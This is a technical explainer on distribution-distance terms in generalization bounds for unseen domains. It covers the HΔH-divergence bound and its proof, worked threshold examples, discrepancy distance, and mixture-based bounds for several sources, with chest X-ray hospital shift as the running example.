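# Distribution-distance terms in generalization bounds for unseen domains: how they are derived, estimated and tested, and why the bounds are loose

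## The setting and the parts of a bound

A generalization bound is an inequality that gives an upper limit on a model's error on new data, based on its error on the training data. Ordinary bounds assume that both sets of data come from the same distribution. That assumption often fails in practice, for example when a hospital buys a new scanner or a company starts selling its diagnostic software abroad. In domain generalization, a model learns from several distributions and then has to work on another one that supplied no training data. Bounds for this case include an additional term, a distance between the training distributions and the new one.

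### Hospitals as domains

A domain is a probability distribution over pairs of an input x and a label y. For software that detects pneumonia in chest X-rays, for example, the input is the image and the label is "pneumonia" or "no pneumonia". Each hospital is a separate domain because its machines, patients and radiologists determine which pairs occur there and how often. The hospitals that supply training data are source domains, and the hospital that will use the software is the target domain.

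Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) tested this case on real data in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*. They trained a neural network on X-rays from two American hospital systems, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center and Mount Sinai, and tested it on X-rays from a third, in Indiana. They measured its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random patient with pneumonia above a random patient without it (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect). The AUC was 0.931 on new images from the two training systems and 0.815 on images from Indiana.

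Much of that drop comes from pooling the two training systems. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images and 1.2% of the NIH images, so a rule that ignored the image and ranked patients by hospital alone scored 0.861 on the pooled test set. A network could also identify the hospital from the image more than 99.9% of the time. Within a single system, the jointly trained model scored 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at NIH, and the Indiana score is no worse than either. The pooled score was high partly because the model recognised where an image came from, which does not help at a new hospital.

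Theorists distinguish two ways a target domain can differ from a source domain. Under covariate shift, the distribution of inputs changes but the probability of each label for a given input stays the same. For example, images from a new MRI scanner can look different because of its calibration and settings (Kouw and Loog, 2018, *An introduction to domain adaptation and transfer learning*). Under concept shift, the way labels depend on inputs changes.

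X-ray collections also show concept shift, because different clinicians and different software label them. In *On the limits of cross-domain generalization in automated X-ray prediction*, Cohen, Hashir and colleagues (2020) examined NIH images that other teams had relabelled. For pneumonia, agreement between the old and new labels was as low as 10% on the F1 score, where 100% is perfect agreement. They concluded that labels explain the models' poor transfer more than images do, since models transferred well for about half of the radiological findings and their performance on the rest varied widely. But image differences could also produce this pattern, since a worse scanner could hide a small nodule while leaving an enlarged heart easy to see.

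A later comparison isolates the effect of the labels better. In *Domain Shift Analysis in Chest Radiographs Classification*, Chandrashekar, Goethert and colleagues (2025) applied a model trained at a Boston hospital to about 91,000 imaging studies from the veterans' health system. For 12 of 14 findings, the AUC did not differ significantly from the AUC on held-out Boston data. For widening of the central chest, it fell from 0.727 to 0.519, close to chance. When the team changed only the software that extracts labels from the radiologists' reports, the AUC for an enlarged heart rose from 0.753 to 0.862.

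Most real shifts change the distribution of inputs as well as the relationship between inputs and labels. For example, a difference in how common pneumonia is, as between Mount Sinai and NIH, usually changes both the mix of images and the odds that an ambiguous image shows pneumonia.

### What the builder knows about the target

Researchers name the learning problem after the target data that training may use. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) compare the alternatives in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*. The available target data determine which parts of a bound researchers can estimate.

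| Data from the target | Usual name | What one can estimate |
|---|---|---|
| None | Domain generalization | Error on the sources; distances between the sources |
| Inputs without labels | Domain adaptation | Also the distance between source inputs and target inputs |
| Inputs with labels | Transfer learning, or adaptation with target labels | Also the target error itself, and any change in how labels depend on inputs |

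Someone who has images from five hospitals but none from a sixth, the target, can measure the distances between the five and assume that the sixth is no further away, but data from the five can't confirm that assumption. Unlabelled images from the sixth hospital would show how different its images are, but not whether there is concept shift. As Kouw and Loog explain, estimating how labels depend on inputs requires seeing both together. For the same reason, Breitholtz and Johansson (2023), in *Practicality of generalization guarantees for unsupervised domain adaptation with neural networks*, call covariate shift a strong assumption that nobody can verify statistically without target labels.

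Domain generalization is therefore the harder problem. *Generalizing to Unseen Domains* (Wang, Lan and colleagues, 2021) defines it as using one or more source domains, all with different distributions, to learn a predictor with the lowest possible error on a test domain that is unavailable during training.

### A bound for a single distribution

The risk, or error, of a classifier h on a domain D is its expected loss there:

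R_D(h) = E[ ℓ(h(x), y) ], with (x, y) drawn from D

The 0-1 loss ℓ is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, so the risk under this loss is the share of mistakes. We cannot observe the risk directly, but we can compute the empirical risk, which is the average loss over a finite sample. The hypothesis class H is the set of classifiers the learner may choose from, such as those given by every setting of the weights in a given network.

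Suppose that H is finite and that n training examples come independently from D. Kouw and Loog quote the standard result. With probability at least 1 − δ, every h in H satisfies

true error ≤ empirical error + √( (ln |H| + ln(2/δ)) / (2n) )

The probability is over the random draw of the training sample. With δ = 0.05, the inequality fails for some classifier in H in at most one draw in twenty. The square root is the sample term, which shrinks as n grows and rises with the size of H and the confidence required.

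With 1,000 candidate classifiers, 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the sample term is 0.023, so a classifier with 5% training error has a true error of at most 7.3%. If H is instead the set of networks with one million 32-bit weights, |H| is 2 to the power 32 million, and the sample term for the same 10,000 examples is about 33, although the error cannot exceed 1.

Labelled target data change the problem because, when a single trained classifier is tested on fresh labelled examples, the class in the formula has size 1. With 1,000 labelled X-rays from the new hospital, the sample term is 0.043, however large the network. According to *Calibrating your confidence* (2026), the best neural network bounds that use only training data remain much weaker than estimates from a held-out test set.

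Counting the classifiers in a class is a crude measure of its richness, and it doesn't work for infinite classes. Three other measures are common, and *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (Redko, Morvant and colleagues, 2020) gives a bound for each.

The VC (Vapnik–Chervonenkis) dimension is the largest number of points that the classifiers in H can label in every possible way. For straight lines in a plane, it is three. For neural networks, it can grow faster than the number of weights, which makes the sample term very large.

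Rademacher complexity measures how well the best classifier in H can match labels set by coin flips, averaged over the flips. A class that fits coin flips well would also fit noise in the real labels, so a low training error is weak evidence of low error on new data. Rademacher complexity tends to give tighter bounds than the VC dimension, which considers only the worst case, because it depends on the distribution of the inputs and averages over labellings.

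PAC-Bayes bounds (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct") limit the average error of classifiers drawn at random from a distribution that training produces, called the posterior. The analyst fixes another distribution, the prior, before seeing the data. The sample term grows with the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two, which measures how far the posterior has moved from the prior.

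### Adding the shift

These results all compare a sample average with its expected value. They rest on Hoeffding's inequality, which, as Kouw and Loog point out, does not bound the expected value under a different distribution. More source data therefore can't close the gap to a new hospital.

Any proof of a useful bound on error in an unseen domain needs a term for the shift. For any classifier h, there could be a hospital whose images are distributed exactly like the training images but whose correct labels always differ from h's predictions, so h would have an error of 1 there. A less contrived example is pure covariate shift, where the images change but the relationship between images and labels does not. If h errs on 1% of source images, it has an error of 1 at a specialist clinic that sees only patients from that 1%. A bound built from source quantities alone would have to hold for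 both the hospital and the clinic, so it could never fall below 1.

Rosenfeld and Garg (2023) state in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy* that bounding error under shift is impossible without assumptions. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz describe the usual assumption in domain generalization, that some statistical regularity holds across both the training domains and the new one. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Extending Rademacher Complexity-Based Generalization Theory to Domain Generalization*, consider only target domains close to a common reference distribution, because they regard the unrestricted problem as infeasible.

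Once there is a term for the shift, most published bounds have the same outline:

target error ≤ source error + domain-shift term + joint error or concept-shift term + sample term

The source error is the model's error on the source domain, where labels exist. The domain-shift term is a distance between source inputs and target inputs. It is often half the HΔH-divergence, which depends on how much the rate of disagreement between two classifiers in H can differ between the domains. The next term covers what a comparison of inputs misses. In older bounds it is the joint error λ, the smallest sum of source and target error that a single classifier in H can reach. Newer bounds include an explicit measure of concept shift instead. The sample term plays the same role as before and usually also covers the error in estimating the distance.

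Breitholtz and Johansson distinguish additive bounds from multiplicative ones, in which a measure of shift multiplies the sample term. A multiplicative bound can omit the joint error if the analyst assumes covariate shift and overlap, meaning that every input possible in the target is also possible in the source. However, a large shift magnifies a sample term that may already be too big.

The usual definition of concept shift breaks down when the source and target inputs don't overlap, as Chen and Xia (2026) show in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*. That definition compares the labels that the two domains give to the same input. Suppose the source is a hospital for adults and the target is a children's hospital. The adult data don't determine a label for an image of an infant's chest, so the comparison can take any value. Chen and Xia instead pair each source input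 with nearby target inputs and compare the labels within the pairs. Their bound still has the form of source error plus covariate shift plus concept shift, and it holds for regression as well as classification. Estimating its concept-shift term still requires labels from both domains.

### True, loose and vacuous

A bound is loose when it lies far above the model's actual error. It is vacuous when it excludes no possible error rate, as with a ceiling of 1 or more. *Model Merging is Secretly Certifiable* (2025) gives the example of a guarantee that the error is below 200%. The ceiling of 33 for the million-weight network is also vacuous, though true. Even a ceiling below 1 may be of little use. On a task with two equally common classes, a coin flip has an error rate of 0.5, so a bound of 0.6 does not show that the model has learned anything.

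For large networks, the classical VC and Rademacher bounds are often vacuous, as *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) notes. Non-vacuous bounds exist when training and test data share a distribution, and most of them use PAC-Bayes. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) lists them, from Dziugaite and Roy's 2017 result for a small network on handwritten digits to recent bounds for large language models, which generally require compressing the model first. A bound across domains starts with a sample term of this kind and adds a term for the shift.

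A vacuous bound can still be useful for ranking models. Suppose the bound is 1.3 for one model and 1.6 for another, and the true errors are 0.08 and 0.15. Picking the model with the smaller bound then gives the better model. The theorem does not guarantee this, and it works only if the slack is about the same for both models, which has to be tested by experiment. Much of the theory of domain shift has been used in this looser way, to guide the design of training methods. Breitholtz and Johansson tabulated 25 bounds for domain adaptation and found that none of the original papers had computed its whole bound for a neural network. By their count, 22 of the 25 contain a term that cannot be estimated without target labels, even under covariate shift and overlap.

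A guarantee has to meet a stricter standard, because it must hold for the particular hospital. Rosenfeld and Garg examined methods that predict a model's accuracy from unlabelled target data. The predictions were good on average over many shifts, so they would be adequate for comparing models. But they overstated the accuracy for a sizeable share of individual shifts, and the overstatement grew as the true accuracy fell.

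A bound can also be too low because its shift term is underestimated. Rosenfeld and Garg's method trains a second classifier to agree with the model on source data and disagree with it on target data, then uses the increase in disagreement from source to target as the shift term. *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* (2025) examines what happens when that training stops short of the largest disagreement. The shift term is then too small, so the bound looks tighter, but the model's true error may exceed it.

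## Deriving the bound for one source and one target

Most theory of error under distribution shift starts from a theorem in *A theory of learning from different domains* (Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, 2010). Four of the six researchers had published an earlier form in 2006, in *Analysis of Representations for Domain Adaptation*. The theorem covers one source, one target and binary classifiers. It bounds the target error by the sum of the source error, half the HΔH-divergence and the joint error λ.

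The labelling rules f_S and f_T give the correct label for every input in the source and target domains, respectively. For any two rules h and g, R_S(h, g) is the share of source inputs that they label differently, and R_T(h, g) is the same share on the target. The source error of h is therefore R_S(h) = R_S(h, f_S).

### Why not total variation

The obvious distance is total variation (TV), the largest difference in probability that two distributions give to any set of inputs. The inputs that a classifier gets wrong form one such set, so its probability cannot change by more than the total variation. This gives a bound almost at once:

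R_T(h) ≤ R_S(h) + TV(S, T) + min( R_S(f_S, f_T), R_T(f_S, f_T) )

The last term is the share of inputs that the two domains label differently, measured on whichever domain gives the smaller share. Ben-David and colleagues state this bound with twice the total variation. Feng and Tian (2024) derive it without the factor of two in *Lecture 2*, slides from a short course on transfer learning.

Ben-David and colleagues reject this distance for two reasons. One is that it can be large even when a classifier's error rate is nearly the same on source and target. Suppose a diagnostic test returns a number between 0 and 1. The source hospital's device reports only even thousandths (0.000, 0.002 and so on), the target's device reports only odd ones, and all 500 possible readings on each device are equally likely. The devices never report the same number, so the total variation is 1 and the bound is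 vacuous. Now suppose software flags every patient above some threshold, and the correct rule is also a threshold. The software errs only on readings between the two thresholds, and any such interval contains as many even as odd thousandths, give or take one. The error rates at the two hospitals therefore differ by at most 1/500, or 0.002.

The other reason is that total variation can't be estimated from samples without assumptions about the distributions. Two batches of X-rays have no image in common, so the total variation between the batches is 1 even if both come from the same hospital. *Testing Closeness of Discrete Distributions* (Batu, Fortnow and colleagues, 2010) studies the easier task of deciding whether two distributions over n possible values are nearly equal or far apart, and gives a test whose sample size grows roughly as n^(2/3). *Optimal Algorithms for Testing Closeness of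 Discrete Distributions* (Chan, Diakonikolas and colleagues, 2013) establishes the best possible rate, which also grows as n^(2/3) for large n. A picture of 28 by 28 pixels, each black or white, has 2^784 possible values, so even this easier task would take roughly 10^157 pictures.

### A distance defined through the classifiers

Total variation considers every set of inputs, including sets that no classifier in H could get wrong. Ben-David and colleagues consider only the sets on which two classifiers from H disagree. The HΔH-divergence is

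d_HΔH(S, T) = 2 · max | R_S(h, h′) − R_T(h, h′) |, over all pairs h, h′ in H

The inputs on which two threshold classifiers disagree form an interval. For the two rounding devices, half the HΔH-divergence is therefore 0.002, while the total variation is 1.

The definition uses disagreements because we can check whether two known classifiers disagree on an image without its label, whereas measuring errors on the target requires target labels. If H has a finite VC dimension, unlabelled samples from both domains are enough to estimate the divergence, though computing it is a separate difficulty, discussed later.

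The distance depends on how rich H is, and Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019) describe the two extremes in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*. The distance between any two domains is zero if H contains only the two constant classifiers, "always yes" and "always no", and it is again the total variation distance if H contains every possible classifier.

The 2006 theorem uses a slightly different distance, defined over the sets of inputs that a single classifier in H labels positive. But its proof compares disagreement sets, and these need not be positive sets of any classifier in H. The 2010 paper instead defines the distance over the disagreement sets.

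### The proof, line by line

Let h* be the classifier in H that attains the joint error λ. The proof goes through h* because the divergence covers only pairs of classifiers in H, and the correct labelling rule may lie outside H. Take any classifier h in H. Then

R_T(h) ≤ R_T(h*) + R_T(h, h*)

This is the triangle inequality for disagreement. If h mislabels an input, then either h* mislabels it too or the two classifiers disagree on it. An input that h* gets wrong and h gets right adds nothing to the error of h, but it adds to the right side twice, once as a mistake of h* and once as a disagreement. The right side therefore exceeds the left by twice the share of such inputs in the target.

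The next line moves the disagreement from the target to the source:

R_T(h, h*) ≤ R_S(h, h*) + | R_T(h, h*) − R_S(h, h*) |

Taking the absolute value adds no slack if the two classifiers disagree at least as often on the target as on the source. If they disagree less often on the target, it turns that improvement into a penalty, and the slack is twice the improvement.

Then the divergence comes in:

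| R_T(h, h*) − R_S(h, h*) | ≤ ½ d_HΔH(S, T)

The right side replaces the pair on the left, h and h*, with the worst pair of classifiers in H. Because h* is unknown, some maximum is hard to avoid. But the worst pair may be two classifiers that no training run would produce, and the gap between the two sides can be almost as large as the distance itself.

The last inequality splits the remaining disagreement into errors:

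R_S(h, h*) ≤ R_S(h) + R_S(h*)

With two labels, h and h* agree whenever both are wrong, so each source input they both get wrong adds nothing to the left side and two mistakes to the right. This often loosens the inequality noticeably, because some inputs are hard for every classifier in the class. In the extreme case h = h*, the left side is zero and the right side is twice the source error of h*.

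Put together, and with R_S(h*) + R_T(h*) written as λ, the four lines give

R_T(h) ≤ R_S(h) + ½ d_HΔH(S, T) + λ

Suppose there is no shift and the classifier in use is the best in H, with an error of 10%. The divergence is zero and λ is 20%, so the bound is 30%, three times the true error. The total-variation bound gives 10%. Feng and Tian point out this drawback of the class-based bounds, which use a smaller distance but have a worse constant when the domains are the same.

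### A shifted interval

A small example shows where the bound becomes loose. Source inputs are uniform on [0, 1] and target inputs on [0.2, 1.2]. H is the set of threshold classifiers, which label an input "yes" if it is at or above some number. The correct threshold is 0.5 in both domains, and the trained classifier's threshold is 0.45.

The learned classifier is wrong between 0.45 and 0.5. That interval has probability 0.05 in both domains, so the source error and the target error are both 0.05. The correct threshold belongs to H, so λ is 0. For the divergence, the worst pair is the thresholds 0 and 0.2. They disagree on a fifth of the source inputs and on none of the target inputs, so half the divergence is 0.2. The bound is

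0.05 + 0.2 + 0 = 0.25

which is five times the true error. All of the slack comes from replacing h and h* with the worst pair. The learned threshold and the correct one disagree equally often in both domains, but the bound includes the price of a pair near the edge of the interval, where the two domains differ.

However, no constant smaller than 0.2 would work for all thresholds. A classifier with its threshold at 1.2 answers "no" to everything in both domains. Its source error is 0.5 and its target error is 0.7, which equals the bound. Because the theorem has to hold for every classifier in H at once, the bound on a good classifier has to allow for the largest increase in error that a bad one could have.

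The mismatch is clearer for larger shifts. If the target is uniform on [0.5, 1.5], every target input is a "yes" and the learned classifier makes no mistakes on the target, yet the bound rises to 0.55.

A change in the labels adds to λ. Suppose the target is again on [0.2, 1.2], but its correct threshold is 0.6 while the source's is still 0.5. Any threshold between 0.5 and 0.6 has a joint error of 0.1, and no threshold does better, so λ is 0.1. The bound on the learned classifier's target error is now 0.35, and the true error is 0.15.

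### The joint error

λ measures whether the source can teach the classifier anything about the target. If λ is large, no classifier in H does well on both domains, and low error on the source is no reason to expect low error on the target. Sicilia, Zhao and Hwang (2021), in *Domain Adversarial Neural Networks for Domain Generalization*, read a small λ as a realizability assumption, meaning that H contains some classifier that is good on both.

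Ben-David and colleagues remark that anyone with enough labelled target data to estimate λ accurately would not need to adapt a source classifier. Redko and colleagues report a first analysis of how to estimate λ consistently, which also uses some labelled target data.

In practice, people argue that λ is small. Ben-David and colleagues treat it as negligible for Amazon reviews, where the task is to tell positive reviews from negative ones and the domains are types of product, such as books and kitchenware. They reason that one classifier that weights positive and negative words should work for every product type. This is reasonable for reviews but harder to defend for chest X-rays, where Cohen and colleagues found that teams labelling the same images for pneumonia can largely disagree.

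λ also depends on H. A richer class usually has a smaller joint error, but it can only increase the distance, because there are more pairs to maximise over, and it usually increases the sample term as well. With the two constant classifiers the distance is zero and λ may be as high as 1. With every possible classifier, and one rule that labels both domains, λ is zero and the distance is the total variation.

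### The sample term

The 2006 theorem replaces the true source error with the training error on m labelled examples, plus

√( (4/m) · ( d · ln(2em/d) + ln(4/δ) ) )

where d is the VC dimension of H and e ≈ 2.718. For the threshold classifiers d is 1. With 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the term is about 0.08, which raises the bound in the shifted-interval example from 0.25 to 0.33.

For a class with a VC dimension of one million and ten million examples, the complexity term is about 1.26, so the bound is vacuous even without distribution shift. The term falls below 1 at about 18 million examples and reaches 0.1 at about four billion.

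The divergence needs an allowance of its own if it comes from samples. With m′ unlabelled inputs from each domain, the 2010 theorem adds

4 · √( (2d · ln(2m′) + ln(2/δ)) / m′ )

This is 0.19 for the threshold classifiers with 10,000 inputs from each domain. If the observed quantities equal the true ones, the bound in the example is 0.05 + 0.08 + 0.2 + 0.19 = 0.52. That is slightly worse than the 0.5 error rate of a coin flip, even though threshold classifiers are about the simplest class there is. The 0.19 is larger than necessary because the paper's lemma on the divergence has a 4 in front of the square root and the theorem uses only half the divergence, so a 2 would be enough in the theorem. That change lowers the total to 0.42.

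On real data, Ben-David and colleagues compared the shape of an approximate bound with the shape of the measured error. They did not use the bound's value as a guarantee, because they had only 1,600 labelled reviews for each type of product and their linear classifiers had a VC dimension of 1,601. They say this is far too little data for meaningful numbers, and the 2006 formula gives a sample term of 2.6 for those figures. The two curves changed in similar ways as they varied the weight on target data, and the weight that minimised the approximate bound also gave a low error.

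More source data shrinks only the sample term, so a few thousand target labels can help more than any number of source labels. Ben-David and colleagues calculated the best mix of source and target examples under the bound, for a VC dimension of 1,601 and a distance term of 0.715, including λ. With about 3,130 or more labelled target examples, the best mix uses no source data, even if the supply is infinite.

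### Other losses

Counting disagreements works for classification. A model that predicts a quantity, such as a patient's blood pressure, is almost always a little off, and what matters is by how much. Mansour, Mohri and Rostamizadeh (2009) extend the distance to such cases in *Domain Adaptation*. For a loss L, let L_S(h, h′) be the average loss on source inputs when h′ supplies the "correct" answers, and define L_T(h, h′) in the same way on the target. The discrepancy distance is

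disc(S, T) = max | L_S(h, h′) − L_T(h, h′) |, over all pairs h, h′ in H

With the 0-1 loss, the discrepancy equals half the HΔH-divergence. With other losses, it depends on the loss as well as on the class. In the shifted-interval example, if H contains the predictors w·x with w between −1 and 1, the discrepancy is 0.4 for the absolute error and 0.96 for the squared error. For the absolute error and positive inputs, it depends only on the mean input of each distribution, so two very different distributions with the same mean have a discrepancy of zero.

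Mansour and colleagues also split the error differently. Let h_S be the classifier in H with the lowest source error and h_T the one with the lowest target error. For a symmetric loss that obeys the triangle inequality,

L_T(h, f_T) ≤ L_T(h_T, f_T) + L_S(h, h_S) + disc(S, T) + L_S(h_S, h_T)

The proof follows the same steps as before. It replaces f_T with h_T on the target, then moves to the source, which adds the discrepancy to the bound. Finally, it replaces h_T with h_S. The absolute error satisfies the conditions. The squared error does not, since the error between 0 and 2 is 4, while the errors between 0 and 1 and between 1 and 2 are only 1 each.

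In this form, the unavoidable part of the target error is L_T(h_T, f_T), the error of the best classifier in H for the target. The other terms limit how much worse h can be. In the case with no shift and a best classifier that errs 10% of the time, h, h_S and h_T are the same classifier and the bound is 10%, while Ben-David and colleagues' bound is 30%.

The bound of Mansour and colleagues can also be looser than that of Ben-David and colleagues. Suppose two classifiers each err on 10% of the inputs in both domains, but on different inputs, so they disagree on 20%. Tiny differences between the domains make one classifier narrowly the best on the source and the other on the target. If the learned classifier is the one that is best on the target, the bound of Mansour and colleagues is about 0.1 + 0.2 + 0 + 0.2 = 0.5, and that of Ben-David and colleagues is about 0.3. The bound of Mansour and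 colleagues also requires target labels, which are needed to find h_T, the best classifier on the target.

Mansour and colleagues also ask how a model trained on the source compares with the one that the same algorithm would have produced from labelled target data. They answer this for kernel methods with a regularisation penalty, a family that includes support vector machines and, for the squared loss, kernel ridge regression. Assume that H contains the target's labelling rule and that the two domains' rules agree on the source sample. Then, at every input, the losses of the two models differ by at most

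κσ · √( disc / μ )

Here disc is the discrepancy between the two samples, μ is the strength of the penalty, κ² is an upper limit on the kernel's value K(x, x), and σ limits how fast the loss changes with the prediction. If κ, σ and μ all equal 1 and the discrepancy is 0.01, the bound on the difference is 0.1. The result holds for every input, not just on average, but it requires assumptions about the labels that cannot be confirmed from unlabelled data.

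### Replacing the joint error with the change in labels

λ mixes two problems. It is large if the domains label the same inputs differently, and it is also large if H is too poor to fit the labels of either domain. Zhao and colleagues wanted a term for the change in labels alone, and proved

R_T(h) ≤ R_S(h) + d(S, T) + min( R_S(f_S, f_T), R_T(f_S, f_T) )

For classifiers with two outputs, d is half the HΔH-divergence. The last term, which also appears in the total-variation bound, does not depend on H and is zero under covariate shift. It shows why matching the two input distributions and keeping the source error low is not enough if the labelling rules differ, which is often overlooked. Zhao and colleagues also prove a lower bound on the error of methods that match the inputs in this way.

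The proof has a gap, though, because it applies the divergence to pairs such as h and f_T, and the divergence covers only pairs in H. The theorem therefore needs both labelling rules to be in H, which its statement leaves out. Without that condition, the bound can fail completely. Suppose that the source hospital sees only healthy patients and the target hospital sees only patients with pneumonia, that one rule labels both correctly, and that H contains only "always healthy" and "always pneumonia". The classifier "always healthy" has a source error of 0. The distance is 0 because constant classifiers disagree either everywhere or nowhere, and the difference between the labelling rules is 0 because they are identical. The bound is therefore 0, but the target error is 1. Ben-David and colleagues' bound correctly gives 1 here, because its λ term is 1.

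If both labelling rules belong to H, the new term is never smaller than λ. The rule f_T makes no mistakes on the target and errs on the source at the rate R_S(f_S, f_T), so λ is at most that rate. By the same argument with f_S, λ is at most the other quantity in the minimum. Zhao and colleagues give an example meant to show that their bound can be tighter, but it contains an error. The source is uniform on [−1, 0] with "yes" above −½, the target is uniform on [1, 2] with "yes" below 3/2, and each classifier in H answers "no" on one interval and "yes" elsewhere. They calculate that λ is 1 and their term is ½. But a classifier that answers "no" only between −1 and −½ is perfect on the source and wrong on half of the target, so λ is also ½.

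## Extending the bound to a target near a mixture of the sources

Ben-David and colleagues' theorem compares the source with the target, so evaluating it requires at least unlabelled target data. Domain generalization provides several sources but no target data. Albuquerque, Monteiro and colleagues (2019), in *Generalizing to Unseen Domains via Distribution Matching*, use the sources to split the distance to the target into a part that can be estimated from source data and a part that depends on the target.

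### Mixtures of the sources

A mixture of the sources is the distribution that results from pooling them in fixed proportions. If 70% of the images in a pool come from one hospital and 30% from another, the pool is a sample from the mixture with weights 0.7 and 0.3. Each source is also a mixture, with all the weight on itself.

Albuquerque and colleagues find the mixture nearest the target and go from the sources to the target through it. The route involves two distances, the gap to the mixture γ and the spread of the sources ε:

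γ = ½ · min d_HΔH(T, M), over all mixtures M of the sources

ε = ½ · max d_HΔH(S_i, S_j), over all pairs of sources

Their theorem then has the form

R_T(h) ≤ Σ π_i R_i(h) + γ + ε + labelling term

Here R_i(h) is the error on source i, and the π_i are the weights of the mixture nearest the target. The labelling term measures how far the target's labelling rule is from a weighted average of the sources' rules, and it is zero under covariate shift.

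The proof starts from the bound of Zhao and colleagues, with the mixture nearest the target as the source. It then replaces the distance between the mixture and the target with the weighted average of the sources' distances to the target. By the triangle inequality, the distance from each source to the target is at most the distance from that source to the mixture plus γ, the distance from the mixture to the target.

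A lemma limits the last distance to ε, because no two mixtures are farther apart than the farthest pair of sources. Let M have weights π_k and let M′ have weights ρ_l. For any set A of inputs,

M(A) − M′(A) = Σ_k Σ_l π_k ρ_l · ( S_k(A) − S_l(A) )

since each set of weights sums to 1. If A is a set on which two classifiers in H disagree, every bracket lies between −ε and ε, by the definition of ε. The right side is a weighted average of the brackets, so it lies in the same range. This holds for every such A, so half the HΔH-divergence between M and M′ is at most ε.

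The theorem inherits the gap in Zhao and colleagues' proof, which is valid only if the labelling rules belong to H. If they don't, the theorem, like theirs, can give a bound of 0 for a classifier that is always wrong on the target.

### The form with halves

Sicilia and colleagues restate the theorem with joint errors, which avoids this problem. They apply Ben-David and colleagues' theorem to each source in turn, average the results with weights φ_i, and then use the triangle inequality as before:

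R_T(h) ≤ Σ φ_i R_i(h) + γ + ε + λ_φ

The term λ_φ is the average, weighted by φ_i, of the joint errors λ_i for each source and the target. The analyst can fix any weights φ_i in advance. They need not be the weights of the nearest mixture, which depend on the target.

Here γ and ε include the factors of one half. Albuquerque and colleagues define the divergence with its factor of 2 but omit the halves from their bound, so the bound holds but its distance terms are twice as large as they need to be.

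With a second source, the shifted-interval example has sources uniform on [0, 1] and [0.4, 1.4] and a target uniform on [0.2, 1.2]. The correct threshold is 0.5 in every domain, so every joint error is 0. The learned threshold is 0.45, so the learned classifier errs on 5% of the inputs in all three domains.

The thresholds 0 and 0.4 disagree on 40% of the inputs from one source and none from the other, so ε is 0.4. For γ, consider the interval from 0.2 to 1.2, which contains the whole target. A mixture with weight w on the first source puts 0.2w of its probability below that interval and 0.2(1 − w) above it, which is 0.2 in total for any w. No other interval shows a larger difference, so γ is 0.2 for every mixture. The bound is

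0.05 + 0.2 + 0.4 + 0 = 0.65

against a true error of 0.05. The formula as Albuquerque and colleagues print it gives 0.05 + 0.4 + 0.8 = 1.25, which is vacuous.

The bound was 0.25 when we used only the first source and knew its distance to the target. Adding the second source raises the bound above 0.5, the error rate of a coin flip, even though the second source is just as close to the target and the classifier does equally well on it.

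### Targets between the sources

The target in this example lies midway between the sources, but it isn't a mixture of them. Mixing patients from a children's hospital and a geriatric hospital gives a population of children and old people, not middle-aged patients. Sicilia and colleagues show the same thing with sources uniform on [0, 2] and [2, 4] and a third distribution uniform on [1, 3]. Every mixture of the two sources puts some probability outside [1, 3], so none equals the third distribution.

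They therefore ask what else could take the place of the mixtures. Their proof uses only one property of the reference distribution S, that its weighted average distance from the sources is no larger than the largest distance between two sources:

Σ φ_i d_HΔH(S_i, S) ≤ max d_HΔH(S_i, S_j)

Any set of distributions with this property can be used. One such set contains every distribution whose halved distance from each source is at most ε. By the lemma, it includes all mixtures of the sources, so the distance from the target to this set is at most γ and can be smaller. A distribution farther than ε from every source never has the property.

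In the example, the target is 0.2 from each source and ε is 0.4, so the target belongs to the larger set. The gap term drops to 0, and the bound drops to 0.45.

Assuming that the target belongs to the larger set means assuming that the new hospital differs from each old one by no more than the old ones differ among themselves. This is easier to discuss with a radiologist than the claim that the new hospital is a weighted pool of the old ones. But the size of the set depends on ε, so training a model's features to make the sources look alike also shrinks the set of targets the assumption covers.

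### Is the spread of the sources needed?

ε contributes 0.4 of the 0.65. A shorter derivation avoids it, because the error on a mixture is exactly the weighted average of the source errors:

R_M(h) = Σ π_i R_i(h)

An image from the pool comes from source i with probability π_i, and h then errs at the rate R_i(h). Applying Ben-David and colleagues' theorem with the nearest mixture as the source gives R_T(h) ≤ R_M(h) + γ + λ, where λ is the joint error of the target and that mixture. The weights π_i are unknown before the target appears, but a weighted average can't exceed its largest member, so

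R_T(h) ≤ max R_i(h) + γ + λ

In the example this is 0.05 + 0.2 + 0 = 0.25.

The proof by Albuquerque and colleagues first bounds the target error by the error on the nearest mixture plus γ plus the labelling term, and only then adds ε. Adding ε loosens the bound, most clearly in their corollary for a target that is itself a mixture of the sources, with the same labelling rule in every domain. The target error then equals Σ π_i R_i(h), but they bound it by Σ π_i R_i(h) + ε, so all of ε is slack.

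In the version by Sicilia and colleagues, ε does make it possible to fix the source weights in advance. A classifier with a low average error over the sources may still do badly on one of them, and the target may resemble that one. ε limits how much worse the classifier can do there.

This protection is usually not worth the looser bound. If one classifier in H is right in every domain, Ben-David and colleagues' theorem implies that the errors of h on any two sources differ by at most ε. The largest source error is then at most the average plus ε, whatever the weights, so the bound with the maximum is never looser than the bound with the average. For example, the threshold 0 has an error of 0.5 on the first source and 0.1 on the second. The bound is 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.7 with the maximum and 0.3 + 0.2 + 0.4 = 0.9 with equal weights, while the true target error is 0.3. The two bounds are equal only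 if all the weight is on the second source.

Fixed weights can still help in two situations. The first is when the sources label similar inputs differently. For the same weights, λ_φ is never larger than the joint error of the mixture and the target, because it allows a different good classifier for each source. The second is when some sources have few examples. A pooled average makes better use of small samples than an estimate of the largest source error, which can be unreliable if even one hospital supplied only 50 images. In other cases fixed weights help less, because anyone who can estimate ε knows which source each example came from and, with labels, can measure the source errors directly.

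### Holding out a source

Removing ε leaves γ, which nobody can estimate before the target appears because it depends on the target distribution. The same source data are compatible with any value of γ. With the two sources above, for example, γ is 0.2 if the target is uniform on [0.2, 1.2] and 1 if it is uniform on [2, 3].

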